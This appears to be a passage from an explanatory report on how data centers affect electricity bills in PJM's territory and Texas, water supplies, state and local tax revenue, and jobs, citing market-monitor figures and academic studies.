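PJM runs the grid in 13 states, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. It holds auctions that pay power plants to commit to being available when demand is highest. Customers cover these *capacity* payments through their bills. For the year starting in June 2025, the auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. Household bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% that June, according to Garimella, although most of the region's new data centers are in other states.

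PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the capacity costs due to data centers by recalculating the auctions without them. It puts the total for the last four auctions at $29.4 billion (Utility Dive, 2026). From January through July 2026, these costs were $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale price of power. That is about one cent per kWh, roughly six times the increase in household prices that the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found.

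Much of the money pays for data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion in costs, including $6.2 billion for centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that expected data centers raised the capacity price by 61%, compared with 4% for those already running or firmly committed. If companies cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid for capacity nobody needed.

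The following auction, in July 2026, also cost about $16.4 billion. Data centers accounted for about $6.3 billion of that, according to *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* (Egan, 2026). Customers will start paying these costs in June 2028, so the effect will last for years even if construction slows.

The monitor's method probably gives a good estimate of the short-run cost, but it does not account for plant closures. Without data centers, prices would have been lower and owners might have closed more power plants, which would have pushed prices back up. Data centers also explain only part of the recent rise in wholesale costs. Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that the total cost of wholesale power in PJM was 50.3% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Capacity costs tripled, but they are a small part of the total, and by my arithmetic they account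 for only about a third of the increase. The monitor adds that data centers did not cause all of that third.

In a *Nature Energy* study, Feng and You of Cornell University estimated that growth in data centers led to $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs on four large US grids in 2025. Data centers paid 38% of this, and the rest fell largely on residents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a blog post based on the university's announcement. The net effect on bills also depends on how much data centers contribute toward existing lines and plants.

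### Forecasts of household bills

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate that household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh if developers completed 371 announced projects in Texas by 2030. Wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. The increase would be 0.92 cents if companies could build new gas plants near the data centers, and 1.87 cents if data centers did not share in transmission costs.

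Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that data centers with their own gas plants would raise costs for everyone else because they would compete with homes for gas and contribute little to the shared grid. An electricity model can miss this drawback.

The table converts the estimates to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kWh and would otherwise pay $150. It assumes that utilities pass PJM's capacity costs on to households in full.

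| Estimate | Area and period | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, per doubling of capacity | 48 states, 2015–2024 | −$4 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | +$2 |
| Rutgers, near a data center | 24 states, 2014–2024 | +$2 |
| MIT | United States, 2010–2024 | +$3 |
| Georgia Tech, after the first data center | Counties sharing a utility with few others | +$5 |
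| PJM's market monitor, capacity costs only | PJM, 2026 | +$10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, 2030 (forecast) | +$9 to +$19 |

The Texas figures are the least certain, because developers often abandon projects they have announced. Kay and colleagues forecast that by 2028 wholesale prices could be 20% higher with moderate construction, and 50% higher if developers build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily.

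Based on these measurements, people in PJM's territory have good reason to worry about their bills, while people elsewhere have more reason to worry about future increases than past ones. NRDC, an environmental group, argues that regulators should go beyond protecting other customers and set data center tariffs high enough to lower everyone else's rates.

### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then can't return to the local supply. The power plants that supply their electricity also consume water. A 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion or so. The second figure depends heavily on how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs is attributed to electricity generation.

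Data centers' on-site use of 17 billion gallons a year is about 47 million gallons a day, or around 0.1% of the roughly 39 billion gallons American public water systems supply daily. The share can be far higher in a small city. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

Newer cooling systems recirculate water in a closed loop and can use as little as a tenth of the water, according to Garimella, but they need more electricity. Based on the laboratory's national averages, cutting on-site water use by 90% would save about 15 billion gallons. If electricity use rose by just over 7%, generating the extra power would use that much water, though at the power plants rather than the data centers. Closed-loop cooling may still be worthwhile for a town with a limited water supply, unless the power plant is in a drier place.

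### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Data centers can bring in money for local governments while costing the state money. Virginia has the longest record. A 2024 review by its legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five places with established data center industries. The state's sales-tax exemption for data centers was worth $928 million in fiscal year 2023.

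A tax break costs the public money only if the company would have come without it. Suppose a state excuses ten data centers from $50 million each in sales tax, and five would have come anyway. The state gives up $250 million from those five. To break even, it needs each of the other five to bring in $50 million in other taxes, after subtracting the cost of any public services the data center needs.

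Research by Gargano and Giacoletti (2025), which Kay and colleagues cite, suggests that state incentives influence where companies build. The state that wins a project benefits, but much of its gain may be another state's loss. If every state offers the same tax exemption, companies have little reason to change their plans and all the states collect less tax.

Local revenue can also arrive late. In Port Washington, the added property tax from the Lighthouse project will first pay for infrastructure. Residents may eventually gain a great deal from a taxpayer this large, but the project is too new for anyone to have measured the benefit.

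### Jobs

Data centers in Wisconsin employ far fewer people after construction than during it. In September 2026, the Port Washington site had about five times as many union construction workers as Microsoft's completed center in Mount Pleasant has full-time employees. Meta's $1 billion center in Beaver Dam would support more than 100 jobs, or up to $10 million of investment per job.

Temporary construction jobs can still add up to a lot of work. If 2,650 people worked in Port Washington for three years, that would be about 8,000 years of employment. Mount Pleasant's 550 employees would take more than 14 years to match it. But some of the construction workers would otherwise have worked on other projects, so the number on a site overstates how many jobs the data center created.

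The American Edge Project, a technology industry group, calls data centers "job engines" that employ electricians, construction crews and engineers. Dollars & Sense's *The High Costs of the Cloud* argues that the industry needs a lot of capital but little labor. Investment in AI infrastructure accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 but only 4% of the economy. Gargano and Giacoletti found that state incentives attracted data centers without a comparable rise in local technology employment, which supports the critics on permanent jobs.

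### Who bears the costs

A data center's neighbors get the noise, the construction traffic and the exhaust from backup diesel generators. The surrounding area also gets construction wages and property taxes, but most of the people who use the data center's AI models and other software live elsewhere.

Higher electricity prices can affect people much farther from a data center than noise does, as New Jersey's bills show. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs in the Cornell study, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). However, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber found that data centers themselves are not systematically located in poorer communities or those with fewer white residents, although companies are moving toward thinly populated areas. They also concluded that relocating data centers would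 do little to reduce their total environmental footprint, which depends mainly on how many data centers companies build.

None of the price studies puts a value on quiet neighborhoods, rural views or the usefulness of AI, so they can't show whether the costs outweigh the benefits overall. Electricity use is also partly guesswork, because about a third of the data centers in Kay and colleagues' data had no published power capacity, and actual use was unknown for all of them. Utilities already record how much electricity each data center uses and what it pays, and regulators could require them to publish those records.
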